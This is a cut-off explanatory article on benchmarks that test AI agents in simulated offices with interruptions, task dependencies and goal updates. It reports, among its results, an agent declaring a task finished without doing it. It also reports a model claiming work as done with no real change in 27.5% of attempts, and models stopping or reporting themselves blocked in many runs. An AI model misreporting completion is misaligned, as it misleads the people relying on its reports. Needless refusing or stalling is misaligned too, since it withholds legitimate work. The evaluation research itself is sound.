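# Simulated workplaces for testing AI agents: interruptions, task dependencies and context switching

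## Why tests of AI agents simulate a working day

A simulated workplace is a test environment in which an AI agent does office work using a controlled set of applications, files and records, often with simulated colleagues to talk to. Testers give the agent a job and then check the resulting files and databases. The first widely used environment, from December 2024, gave the agent one complete assignment at a time. Several built in 2026 are closer to a real working day because new work arrives before earlier work is finished, some assignments need the results of others, and requirements change partway through.

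A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In this field, it counts as an agent when software lets it use tools (to open a file, send a message or run a program, for example) and returns each result so that it can choose the next step. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, the instructions, the history of the work so far and any longer-term memory. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and calls the instructions and tools "scaffolding", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for reading test results, because a score always reflects both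 the model and the harness.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. Instructions, messages and tool results all take up space in it. Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills, so errors can start before it is full. When a long job is about to overflow the window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older history with a shorter summary. The summary may leave out a detail that turns out to matter later, which is a risk for an agent that leaves a task at ten and returns to it at noon.

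### An audit, a meeting and a budget plan

Suppose an agent in the finance department of a small firm is asked at 9:00 to audit the last quarter's transactions. It has until the end of the day to match each of 300 payments to a receipt, list the ones that do not match, and report the total spent. At 10:00, with 140 payments checked, the agent has to attend a meeting, which in a simulation usually means reading and answering colleagues' messages in a chat channel. In the meeting, a manager asks for a budget plan by 16:00. The plan has to start from the audit's total. The agent returns to the audit at 10:30, and at 11:30 the head of finance tells it to leave out travel payments because another team is reviewing them.

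Testers call a condition that they add to make the same underlying work harder a stressor. This day contains four.

The meeting is a preemption because the agent must suspend the audit to do something else. To return to the audit later (resumption), the agent must recover both what the task required and how much of it was done. An agent that has lost its place may check 140 payments twice or skip some.

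The budget plan depends on the audit because it needs a number that only the audit can supply. It also depends, less visibly, on the meeting, because the agent finds out about the plan only by attending. The 16:00 deadline also changes the audit's priority. At 9:00 the agent could spend the whole day on the audit, but by 10:30 it has to finish the audit early enough to leave time for the plan.

The message at 11:30 is a goal update, an interruption that changes the task in progress. It affects finished work as well as remaining work, because some of the 140 payments that the agent checked before the meeting are for travel and now have to come out of the total. If the agent has already put a provisional total into a draft of the plan, it has to correct the draft too, or the budget could be wrong even if the audit is flawless.

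Most tests of agents include none of this. They measure linear execution, which means doing one fully stated task from start to end while nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. A tester could split the day above into three linear tasks: an audit without travel, a set of meeting notes, and a budget plan with the total supplied. An agent might pass all three and still hand in the wrong plan at 16:00. When the tasks are separated, the tester has already done part of the job by deciding what comes first, adding the correction to the instructions, and carrying the number from one document to the other.

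To measure how often agents that can do each task separately fail to complete the whole day, researchers need an environment in which the clock, the colleagues and the files can all affect one another. They also need to check the results directly, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the invented day, the equivalent check is to open the budget file at 16:00 and look at the number.

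### What interruption costs people

Researchers described working days full of interruptions and task switches two decades before anyone tested AI agents on them. In *A Diary Study of Task Switching and Interruptions*, Czerwinski, Horvitz and Wilhite (2004) asked eleven experienced computer users, including a stockbroker, a web designer and a boat salesman, to log every task for a week. The ten whose diaries were analysed switched tasks about 50 times over the week and recorded 0.7 interruptions per task. They rated tasks they returned to after an interruption as harder to switch to than other tasks.

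Those returned-to tasks also lasted much longer, 120 minutes on average compared with 45 for the others. But they were different tasks, with more documents, and a longer task leaves more time for the telephone to ring. The diaries therefore don't show that interruption more than doubles the time a task takes, though later writers have read the study in roughly that way. Measuring how much time an interruption adds would require comparing the same work with and without it.

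Diaries depend on what people remember to write down. For *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) instead followed 24 managers, analysts and developers at an outsourcing company for about three days each, timing their actions to the second. They grouped these actions into "working spheres", each made up of all the calls, emails and documents that serve one purpose, such as fixing a client's problem. People spent an average of 11 minutes in a sphere before switching or being interrupted, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption.

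Workers resumed 77% of the interrupted work on the same day. On average, they returned to it after 25 minutes and 26 seconds, having worked in 2.26 other spheres in between. This time varied widely (the standard deviation was almost 55 minutes), and it does not include how long workers then needed to concentrate again. Mark and colleagues relied mainly on workers' own accounts for evidence of how hard it was to resume a task. One worker said, "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing."

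The workers found interruptions helpful when they concerned their current work. One manager called these "interactions" and used "disruptions" only for those that pulled him to another subject. His distinction is similar to the one between a goal update and a preemption, although a goal update can still do damage when it undoes finished work.

Programmers' work can be tracked more exactly because their editing software can log every action. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, treating any pause of 15 minutes or more as a break between sessions. They measured "edit lag", the time from a programmer's return to the first change in the code. It was under a minute in only 10% of the sessions with any editing, and over 30 minutes in about 30%. In the recordings that tracked navigation through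 the code, programmers started editing without first visiting another part of the program only about 7% of the time.

Edit lag is at best an upper bound on the time it takes to resume work. Parnin and Rugaber did not know why each break had happened, and a programmer who spends half an hour looking for a fault before changing a line is already working. Still, looking around before editing fits what programmers report. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes to resume interrupted work.

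The comparison missing from the diaries came from a laboratory. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, set up a simulated office for 48 people, most of them German students, who played a human resources manager with an inbox to clear. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails. During one batch nobody disturbed them. During the other two a "supervisor" broke in about every two minutes, by telephone or instant message, with questions on the same subject or on something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. This is a matched design, in which the same work is done with and without the stressor, and it gave an unexpected answer:

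| Condition | Minutes on the emails, interruptions excluded | Errors per email | Stress (scale of 1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 22.8 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| Same subject | 20.3 | 1.93 | 9.5 |
| Different subject | 20.6 | 1.84 | 9.1 |

Interrupted people worked faster, with no significant difference in errors, but felt more stress and frustration. They also wrote slightly shorter emails. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. The subject of the interruption did not affect their speed, contrary to what office workers had reported in 2005.

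This experiment probably doesn't do much to overturn the field studies. An uninterrupted email took under two minutes and had little to do with the next one, so a person who broke off lost hardly anything. Someone interrupted during an audit, after checking 140 payments, could lose much more. The experiment does establish that the number of interruptions alone predicts little, and that a test has to specify what the worker could lose.

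The human figures do not carry over to agents. As long as the morning's work is still in the context window, an agent has an exact record of which payments it has checked, whereas most analysts would not remember this exactly after a meeting. If compaction has removed that record, or the harness starts a new session, the agent can lose all of it. To guard against this, Anthropic recommends that agents keep notes in a file outside the context window and read them back later.

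### From single assignments to an office that changes

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing this line of work has to a starting point. It simulates a software start-up with real office programs: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project management and RocketChat for messages. A language model plays the colleagues, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. The 175 tasks cover software, project management, finance, human resources and administration, and took about 3,000 person-hours to make.

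Each task has its own starting state, instructions and checks. The office is realistic, but execution is linear in the sense used above, because the agent works on one task with no others waiting. Colleagues can supply missing information, but they don't interrupt with new work.

Scoring works through checkpoints, intermediate results worth a set number of points. The success rate counts only the tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. For partial credit, Xu and colleagues use the formula

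S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × S_full,

where S_full is 1 for a fully completed task and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three points out of four therefore scores 0.375, not 0.75. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and reached 39.3% on the partial score, which implies that it earned about 48% of the available points on an average task.

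Some of the failures resemble those in the invented day. In one task the agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, and the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. It dropped work that came up in conversation, even though nothing else was competing for its attention. Results also depended on the harness. With the same model, GPT-4o, one harness completed 8.6% of the tasks and another 4.0%. The second harness handed web browsing to a separate agent, which often ran out of steps and then, on the next attempt, failed to pick up where it had stopped. So an agent can have trouble resuming work within a single task, even without an outside interruption.

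The 30% result is out of date because the models tested are now several generations old. The abstract of *TheAgentCompany*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, described longer and harder tasks as beyond the reach of the systems of the time. Newer agents have been tested on other benchmarks, such as Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads on it with a pass rate of 45.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro at 43.4%. Because the two benchmarks use different tasks, the gap between their scores doesn't measure how fast agents have improved.

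The environments have changed too. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reused the simulated start-up to test agents with a much larger set of tools. Designers tend to build an office around the task, which leaves little to search through, so *WorkWorlds* (2026) built the company before the tasks. Agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria there, against 76.7% in environments built around each task, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). Much of the difficulty was in finding information. In the full company, 175 checks failed because the agent never reached the evidence, compared with 63 in the task-specific version.

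A more detailed simulated office may still not change while the agent works. *DynaWeave* (2026) separates tests that vary the starting conditions from tests in which something changes during the work. AndroidWorld, a collection of phone tasks, mainly varies the starting conditions. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test from 2025, both the agent and the simulated user can change the shared environment. The office simulations followed in 2026, beginning in January with Trainee-Bench. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) introduced this test, which uses dynamic, time-limited workplace scenarios.

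*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test on a real desktop system, can send the agent emails or chat messages while it works, to check whether it keeps watching those channels and revises decisions it has already made. The 11:30 message about travel payments would fit there. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the agent works through a sequence of tasks in one simulated application, and a rule or a resource changes without notice before some of them. Part of what the agent learned earlier still holds and part is out of date, and it can find out which only from the results of its own tool calls. In the invented firm, an equivalent change would be the finance system starting overnight to record refunds as payments, with nobody mentioning it at the meeting.

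## How a simulated working day is built and run

Trainee-Bench casts the agent as a newly hired intern and builds each working day from task templates. *The Agent's First Day* describes the procedure in detail, from the templates to the final score. Other simulated workplaces need the same basic parts, but they differ widely in where the tasks come from, what advances the simulated time and who plays the colleagues.

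### From a template to a day's work

The library holds 181 hand-written templates. Each one fixes the logic of a kind of task, such as auditing transactions, attending a meeting or planning an advertising campaign, and leaves the particulars open. A random seed (a number that makes a random process repeatable) fills them in. From the seed, the generator draws people, P_rnd, and data, D_rnd. The template r_i then turns these into a task:

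{P_rnd, D_rnd} → r_i → {D_task, C, K}

D_task is the written assignment, C is a set of checkpoints, and K is the set of clues that the agent needs. A different seed changes the audit's payments, file names and manager, so an agent can't pass by remembering an earlier version.

The agent receives the task description, D_task, but not K, the clues it needs to complete the task. A clue may be a manual, a password or something that a colleague mentions only when asked. In the simulated finance department, for example, the agent might be asked to audit last quarter's transactions and have to find the handbook that defines a valid receipt. If it guesses the definition instead, it can produce an audit that looks complete but is wrong.

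The generator builds each day by picking two to six tasks at random and placing them on one timeline with separate deadlines. Some tasks, such as a 10:00 meeting, have a fixed time and interrupt whatever the agent is doing. Some also lead to new assignments, as when the manager asks for a budget plan during the meeting. The main test has 50 of these days, and GLM-5, the best model tested, completed 45% of the tasks.

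Combining task templates can create unintended conflicts. Two tasks may use files with the same name, or both may need a clue from the same manager. The designers therefore require unique names throughout the day and specify which question a colleague must be asked before giving each clue.

*The Agent's First Day* writes the situation at step t as

m_t = {s_agent, s_NPC, s_file, s_data},

where the entries describe the agent, the colleagues ("NPC" is the video-game term "non-player character"), the files and the databases. When the agent takes an action a_t, a transition function T gives the next situation:

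T(m_t, a_t) = m_(t+1).

For example, if the agent marks the 141st payment as checked, s_file changes and the databases stay the same. The notation has no separate term for events the agent doesn't cause, such as the clock reaching 10:00. A fuller version would be T(m_t, a_t, e_t), where e_t stands for any outside events due during the step.

The score for a day with N tasks is

S = (1/N) × Σ (checkpoints passed in task i ÷ checkpoints in task i).

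Suppose the agent in the invented day does everything well except that it overlooks the 11:30 message about travel payments. The checkpoints here are invented too:

| Task | Checkpoints | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | all payments checked; report delivered on time; travel left out; total correct | 2 of 4 |
| Meeting | attended at 10:00; manager's request answered | 2 of 2 |
| Budget plan | delivered by 16:00; every department covered; starts from the correct total | 2 of 3 |

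The score is (0.5 + 1 + 0.667) ÷ 3 = 0.72, even though the day ended with a wrong budget. The success rate is 0.33, because the agent fully completed only the meeting. The partial-credit formula from *TheAgentCompany*, which halves the credit for any incomplete task, would give 0.53.

The agent overlooked one message and lost three checkpoints, two in the audit and one in the plan. If the tester instead compared the plan with the agent's own audit total, the plan would pass and the day's score would be 0.83. Either choice is acceptable, but a designer who links tasks has to decide whether one mistake should count once or twice. The formula also gives every task in a day equal weight, so an agent that attended the meeting and did nothing else would earn 0.33.

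Some of Trainee-Bench's checkpoints cover how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. In a task about a failing website, the agent loses a point if it doesn't ask the human resources department who maintains the site. It would presumably lose that point even if it found the right person in a staff list.

### A company with a past

Tasks drawn at random are mostly unrelated. *The Agent's First Day* lists the lack of complex causal links between tasks as a limitation. In a real firm, a shared history links the tasks, so Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, generated the company first and took the tasks from it.

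AutoBuddy-Bench starts from a short description of a business. In 22 stages, the software creates a workforce with dated employment histories, then projects, accounts and access rights, then six months of events. It stores all this in a temporal graph, a network of people, projects and records that includes the dates between which each fact was true. The graph can be used to look up, for example, who was responsible for an account on 3 June. The software then turns the graph into emails, chats, calendars and files, using a language model to write the documents. It links each document mentioned in a task to an exact version of the data behind it, and rejects the whole build if a link is missing.

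The correct outcomes come from the same graph. In one example, three training runs finish at a machine-learning lab that allows comparisons only between runs trained on the same data. Run B has the lowest error but used more data, so Run A is the correct one to promote. Ordinary code computes the correct choice from the records and the rule before any agent sees the office.

The agent receives one employee's workspace on one date and must list the tasks that the employee owes, without being told what they are. It must ignore requests that somebody has already answered or that belong to a colleague. Each task it finds then runs in a fresh session with permission to make changes. Afterwards, software compares the workspace with its earlier state. An email counts only if it reached the right mailboxes, a document counts only if its content or audience changed, and each business record must match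 the expected result. By this check, GPT-5.4 mini reported work as done without making any gradable change in 27.5% of its attempts.

Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each on 120 tasks. The end-to-end score averages work quality over all gradable tasks and counts tasks the agent never found as zero. It ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. The weakest model missed half the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one or two per run but scored 0.54, because in 41% of its attempts it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked.

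Whether stopping to ask is a failure depends on how clear the request was. In one case, a manager asked by email for every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more to be sent, whatever its due date. The same day, the manager asked in a chat for all past-due unsent invoices to be sent. GPT-6 Luna read these as two versions of one rule, asked which applied, and sent nothing. The benchmark treats them as separate tasks, so the model scored zero on both, though a careful human assistant might have asked the same question.

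Another request, made in a chat, asked which computing jobs had failed and why, and mentioned that the requester "still hasn't had anything on it by email". GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right jobs and reasons but scored zero because it answered in the chat. Claude Opus 5.5 sent the same facts by email and got full credit. The request did hint at email, but such a strict check partly measures how an agent interprets hints.

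All 120 tasks come from one simulated company, so it isn't clear how far the ranking would hold in another. AutoBuddy-Bench has a much more detailed history than Trainee-Bench, but the agent works on a snapshot, so no meeting starts and no manager changes a requirement while it is busy.

### What moves the clock

A simulated working day needs a clock so that a 10:00 meeting can interrupt an audit. The simplest rule is to advance the clock with the agent's steps, say one simulated minute per tool call. How much an agent gets done before a meeting or deadline then depends on how it divides its work into tool calls. An agent that opens receipts one at a time will still be working on the audit at 10:00, but an agent that writes a short program to match all 300 payments may finish at 9:05. In that case the meeting doesn't interrupt the audit, but the tester still records that the agent handled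 an interruption well.

A clock that follows real computing time has the same weakness with a fast agent. A tester can avoid this by tying the interruption to progress, so that the meeting starts once the agent has checked 140 payments. *The Agent's First Day* doesn't state which rule Trainee-Bench uses. A log shows the simulated time as 09:00 on 1 October while the computer's clock reads 18:11 on 31 December, so the two are separate, but this doesn't show how much work an agent can do before a meeting.

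Gaia2 shows most clearly how much the choice matters. Researchers at Meta built it on Agents Research Environments, a platform they introduced in *ARE* (2025). The agent assists the owner of a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. The benchmark has 800 scenarios written by people, plus 320 variants that add noise or replace apps with other agents.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes each scenario as a graph of events. An event can be set for a fixed time or triggered once other events have happened or a condition holds, as the progress-based meeting would need to be. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a message can arrive during that time. The harness adds waiting notifications to the agent's context before the next call to the model, so an interruption can't stop the model partway through its output. When the agent has nothing to do,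 it can call a wait tool, and the simulation jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so a scenario that would take hours can run in minutes.

The tester also decides which events produce a notification. By default, new emails and messages do. At the lowest setting, only messages from the phone's owner do, and the agent has to check the inbox to find anything else. The 11:30 message about travel payments would interrupt the agent by default, but at the lowest setting it would test whether the agent checks its mail.

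One group of scenarios, called Time, requires the agent to act within short windows. In one example, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering a cab and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran this group both normally and in an "instant" mode, where generating text takes no simulated time. In instant mode, the score of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

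With the normal clock, more reasoning helped GPT-5 on ordinary multi-step tasks (the Execution group) and hurt it on timed ones:

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Execution | Time, normal clock |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The score of zero therefore shows that GPT-5 was slow, but it is little evidence of whether the model could plan around a deadline. Even in the instant setting, where thinking took no simulated time, GPT-5 failed about two thirds of the timed scenarios. The harness may explain some of those failures, because it makes one tool call at a time and some scenarios need several actions almost at once. The instant result is probably more informative for office work, because ninety seconds of thought can make an agent miss a three-minute cab deadline but hardly matters for a budget due at 16:00.

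Newer scores are hard to find. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still listed only entries from September 2025. GPT-5 led overall with 42.1%, and Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best Time score, 8.5%, but both models are several generations old. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version from August, leaves out Time and two other groups on the grounds that frontier agents are furthest from mastering them, even in English. Timed scenarios had therefore probably not become easy by then, but the paper gives no score for them.

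A clock based on real computing time has a further drawback, which is that a busy server can make a model look worse. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of interactive problems, offers a clock that counts tokens instead, the short pieces of text that a model generates one after another. If B is the number of tokens that correspond to one interval between observations, and f the number of observations per simulated second, then generating n tokens delays the action by

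Δt = n ÷ (B × f).

With B = 25 and f = 2, the model has 50 tokens per simulated second, so 9,000 tokens of reasoning would use up all three minutes in the cab example. The result no longer depends on the server, but a fixed rate treats all models as equally fast per token, which they aren't.

Simulations that span weeks usually let time jump. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), where agents follow weeks of replayed real events, the clock advances only when the agent waits, so thinking takes no simulated time. This is reasonable when the agent acts only occasionally. Jumping becomes a problem while a program the agent started is still running, because the clock may jump ahead before the program finishes. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for testing agents that learn over time, therefore runs the clock at normal speed while the agent or a background job is busy.

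*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole organisations to generate realistic assignments. Its clock slows down or pauses when unfinished work piles up, which keeps the organisation from collapsing under its backlog. This rule would be a poor choice for testing whether an agent can keep up, since the day gets longer whenever the agent falls behind.

### Scripted and improvised colleagues

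The manager who asks for the budget plan can be just a prepared message with a trigger. Gaia2 often works this way. In one scenario, the agent asks the phone owner's mother for a password in a chat, and a scheduled event delivers her answer by email. Her answer is the same in every run, so all agents face the same test. But a prepared message can't answer a question its author did not foresee.

Trainee-Bench uses a language model to play each colleague and scripts most of what the model may write. The instructions for Sarah Thomas, a marketing manager, pair questions with replies. If the intern asks how to plan an advertising strategy, Thomas is to name a handbook and its location. If the intern asks how to complete missing data, she is to name a different manual. The instructions forbid additional details. When an agent described a campaign's budget, city and target group and asked which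 channels would work best, Thomas replied only with the handbook's location.

The model has to match the agent's message to one of the prepared questions, and it can choose the wrong one. In a second exchange, an agent wrote that it was analysing sales data and couldn't download the manuals. Sarah Thomas replied with the name of the manual for missing data. Her instructions also contain an entry for common questions about the company, which points to a general guide for interns, and a vague message could match either entry. If the model picks the wrong one, the agent follows the wrong guidance and loses the points.

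The simulated colleagues in OfficeTown have much more freedom. In the main example, GPT-5.5 plays all twelve employees of a financial modelling firm. Each has a role, a manager, private files and a record of open commitments, and they hold meetings, delegate work and ask for revisions. Over 181 simulated days, the firm's collection grew from 27 to 497 files. A live office would unfold differently for every agent tested, so Wei and colleagues instead take an assignment from the simulation, with the files available when it arose, and start every agent from that fixed copy.

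The competence of the model behind the other characters can affect a score about as much as that of the agent under test. In one variant of Gaia2, the agent can't use the apps directly and has to send requests to other agents that operate them. With Llama 4 Maverick in both roles, the pair completed 8.5% of the scenarios. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet in one of the two roles, the result was between 16% and 19%, and with Claude in both, it was 29.3%.

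The choice of simulator model can have a larger effect when that model simulates the entire environment. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 382 professional tasks in which a language model, instead of real software, generates the response to every tool call. Eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of the tasks when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, and only 29.3% with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents.

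Hu and colleagues compared runs of the same agent with different simulators. In three tasks with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the agent acted sensibly but failed because of the simulator's errors. In a hospital task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them instead of the room it was supposed to free. In another task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off a staff list. In the third, it refused a product return because a deadline had passed, although the task contained no such rule.

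Part of the drop could come from Hu and colleagues having selected the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator. But scores fell by less than five points with Qwen 3.5 Plus, which was not used in the selection either. It also ranked the agents similarly to Gemini 3 Flash, agreeing on the order of 24 of the 28 pairs. A good simulator therefore seems usable for comparing agents, but the absolute scores depend on both the agent and the simulator.

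*The Agent Board* (2026), a proposal for coordinating long-running agents, says that simulated clocks and people are cheaper and more repeatable, but may hide behaviour that appears only with real ones.

### Days that nobody could finish

When an agent fails a task, the results don't show whether the agent was incapable or the task was impossible. Tasks are often impossible because of errors in the records. Gaia2's generator creates the contacts first and then checks emails and calendar entries against them, so that no email comes from a person who doesn't exist. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that some inconsistencies remain. A message may have a time that clashes with the calendar, or mention a photo that isn't in the file system. In the invented audit, an email might similarly mention a receipt that no one put in the folder. The agent would correctly report the payment as unmatched,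 but would be marked wrong if the answer key was written from the email.

Developers usually check a finished environment by running a known solution through it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which brings many benchmarks into a common format, reports that Gaia2's reference actions pass in all 800 scenarios. This shows that a solution exists and that the checking software accepts it, but not that an agent could work it out, because the reference actions come from people who already knew the answer. Froger and colleagues offer some evidence that the solutions can be worked out, reporting that an average human annotator can solve every task.

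Hu and colleagues instead ran each task several times, with and without a reference plan, and discarded tasks with a success rate of zero. This removes impossible tasks, but also possible ones that were too hard for the models of the day. Wei and colleagues asked 71 professionals to judge whether OfficeTown's tasks were clear, realistic and feasible. Their feedback covers 394 of the final 406 tasks, although some tasks changed again after the review.

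The checking software also needs testing. Gaia2's checker compares each change the agent makes with the reference actions. On 450 runs that people had labelled, it agreed with the labels 98% of the time. A language model judging alone agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it passed were correct, so relying on it would have made weak agents look much better than they were.

All these checks happen before the test begins, which may be too early when a day has several tasks. AutoBuddy-Bench runs an employee's tasks one after another in the same workspace. In some runs, an agent's work on one task changed the records that a later task started from, so the later task's expected outcome no longer made sense. Chen and colleagues exclude such a task if the agent attempted it and failed, but keep it if the agent passed, which biases the scores slightly upwards. Each run had between zero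 and seven exclusions. Counting seven exclusions as failures would lower a score of 0.70 to about 0.66.

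## Interruptions that change the task in progress

A goal update reaches an agent that has already acted on the old instructions. In the invented day, the agent has checked 140 payments and perhaps drafted a total when the head of finance tells it to leave out travel. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark that tests this situation on the web. It uses the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, which take place on self-contained websites including a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a map and the code-hosting program GitLab.

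### Adding, correcting and withdrawing a requirement

For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the original request to make it incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, then wrote a later message that repairs it. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a wrong one, and a retraction removes a condition the user no longer wants. The 11:30 message counts as an addition because it adds a condition, even though it leaves the agent with fewer payments to check.

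The rewritten request and the message together have to mean the same as the original request, so the original answer key still applies. The correct answer also has to be different without the message. Zou and colleagues checked this by hand for every message.

The researchers timed the interruption by the agent's progress rather than by a clock. They first let the agent carry out the rewritten request undisturbed and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message, and let the agent continue. If the agent had taken ten actions, the message came after the sixth.

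The main measure is the share of tasks completed within k actions of the message:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k].

N is the number of tasks, τ_i is the number of actions between the message and success in task i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five tasks, after 3, 8, 8 and 14 actions. Then SR(5) is 20%, SR(10) is 60% and SR(30) is 80%.

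When the message was an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 38%, while three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) ended between 23% and 30%. Agents that succeeded mostly did so quickly, but the tasks are short. Uninterrupted runs of the incomplete requests averaged 11 to 15 actions, so the message typically came after seven to nine. These agents had much less to redo than an auditor that has already reviewed 140 payments.

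Zou and colleagues compared each of these runs with one in which the agent got the same rewritten request but no message. This gives four possible outcomes for each task. For Claude Opus 4.5 they were:

| Kind of update | Succeeded only with the message | Succeeded only without it | Succeeded both times | Failed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 70 | 1 | 21 | 73 |
| Revision | 86 | 1 | 3 | 75 |
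| Retraction | 41 | 6 | 44 | 74 |

(Two captions in the paper's appendix swap the labels for the first two outcomes. Read that way, corrections would have spoiled 86 tasks, which contradicts the success curves.)

With the message, Opus completed between 52% and 55% of the tasks of each kind. Without it, Opus completed 13% of the additions, 2% of the revisions and 30% of the retractions. A wrong detail almost guarantees a wrong answer, but an agent that follows an unnecessary restriction may still get the right one. For example, if the cheapest mug in a shop is blue, an agent looking for the cheapest blue mug will still choose correctly. Opus completed 50 retraction tasks without the message, which suggests that the message was not always necessary, despite the rule.

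Additions made all six models write more, but changed their average number of actions by less than one. Haiku generated an average of 5,595 tokens per task, compared with 3,896 without the message, and much of the extra text came from tasks that it failed both times. Opus generated 138 more tokens per task. Five of the six models wrote less with revisions than without the message, and five of the six also wrote less with retractions. All six took fewer actions with retractions.

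### Why more updates raised the score

Zou and colleagues also tried requests with several faults at once, which up to three messages repaired one by one. The success rates rose with nearly every message:

| Model | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
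| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

This doesn't show that interruptions help agents, because every run had to satisfy the corrected request, and an agent that got no messages never learned of the corrections. It is like asking an agent to audit the wrong quarter, never telling it about the mistake, and then marking it down for auditing that quarter.

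To measure how much an interruption lowers an agent's success rate, a tester needs a separate run in which the agent gets the complete, correct request from the start. Let F be the success rate of that run, U the rate with a late update and B the rate with no update. Then U − B is the gain from the information, and F − U is the loss from getting it late. For Opus with additions, U is 55% and B is 13%, but Zou and colleagues report no F. The loss would be 1 point if F were 56% and 25 points if it were 80%. A WebArena-Lite score from another study could serve as F only if it came from the same harness.

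The published results allow a rougher comparison. An agent ends up with the complete request whether the repairs come in one message or three. Opus completed 52% to 55% of the tasks after one message, but only 42% after three. Sonnet (39% to 44%, then 41%) and Haiku (37% to 38%, then 39%) had no such drop. Spreading the repairs over three messages may therefore have lowered Opus's completion rate by ten percentage points or more, without lowering the other two models' rates. The requests initially had different faults in the two experiments, so I would not rely heavily on this comparison.

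The evidence on timing is weaker still. Zou and colleagues moved the message to 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through the task, and concluded that large models do better with later updates and smaller ones do worse. But their table very likely contains copying errors. Haiku's results at three of the four positions match DeepSeek's to the decimal on every website, Mistral's result at 80% matches Qwen's, and Haiku's score at 60% is given as 27.9%, ten points below its score in the main experiment. Opus's scores, which do not have these errors, were 47%, 56%, 55% and 57% from the earliest position to the latest.

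### A new starting point and an old route

In one task on the map site, the agent reads an update but still gives the wrong answer. The user asks how walking to Carnegie Mellon University compares with driving. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the trip starts at Randyland.

In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the new starting point but leaves the old one in the "From" field. The site has already calculated walking and driving times from downtown, and the agent reports the difference between them. In the successful run, the agent replaces the entry in the "From" field and has the site recalculate the routes before comparing the times.

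This update invalidates both the form entry and the route the site calculated from it, although Zou and colleagues say their updates leave earlier progress valid. The agent has to work out which of its earlier results depended on the old assumption and redo them. Similarly, an auditing agent that takes the travel payments off its list also has to revise the draft of the budget plan.

A tester who reads only the agent's messages could miss this error, because the agent did mention Randyland. The "From" field shows the error. Zou and colleagues say that agents often carry on with stale assumptions, but they don't count how many of the failures result from this.

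### Interrupting a model while it reasons

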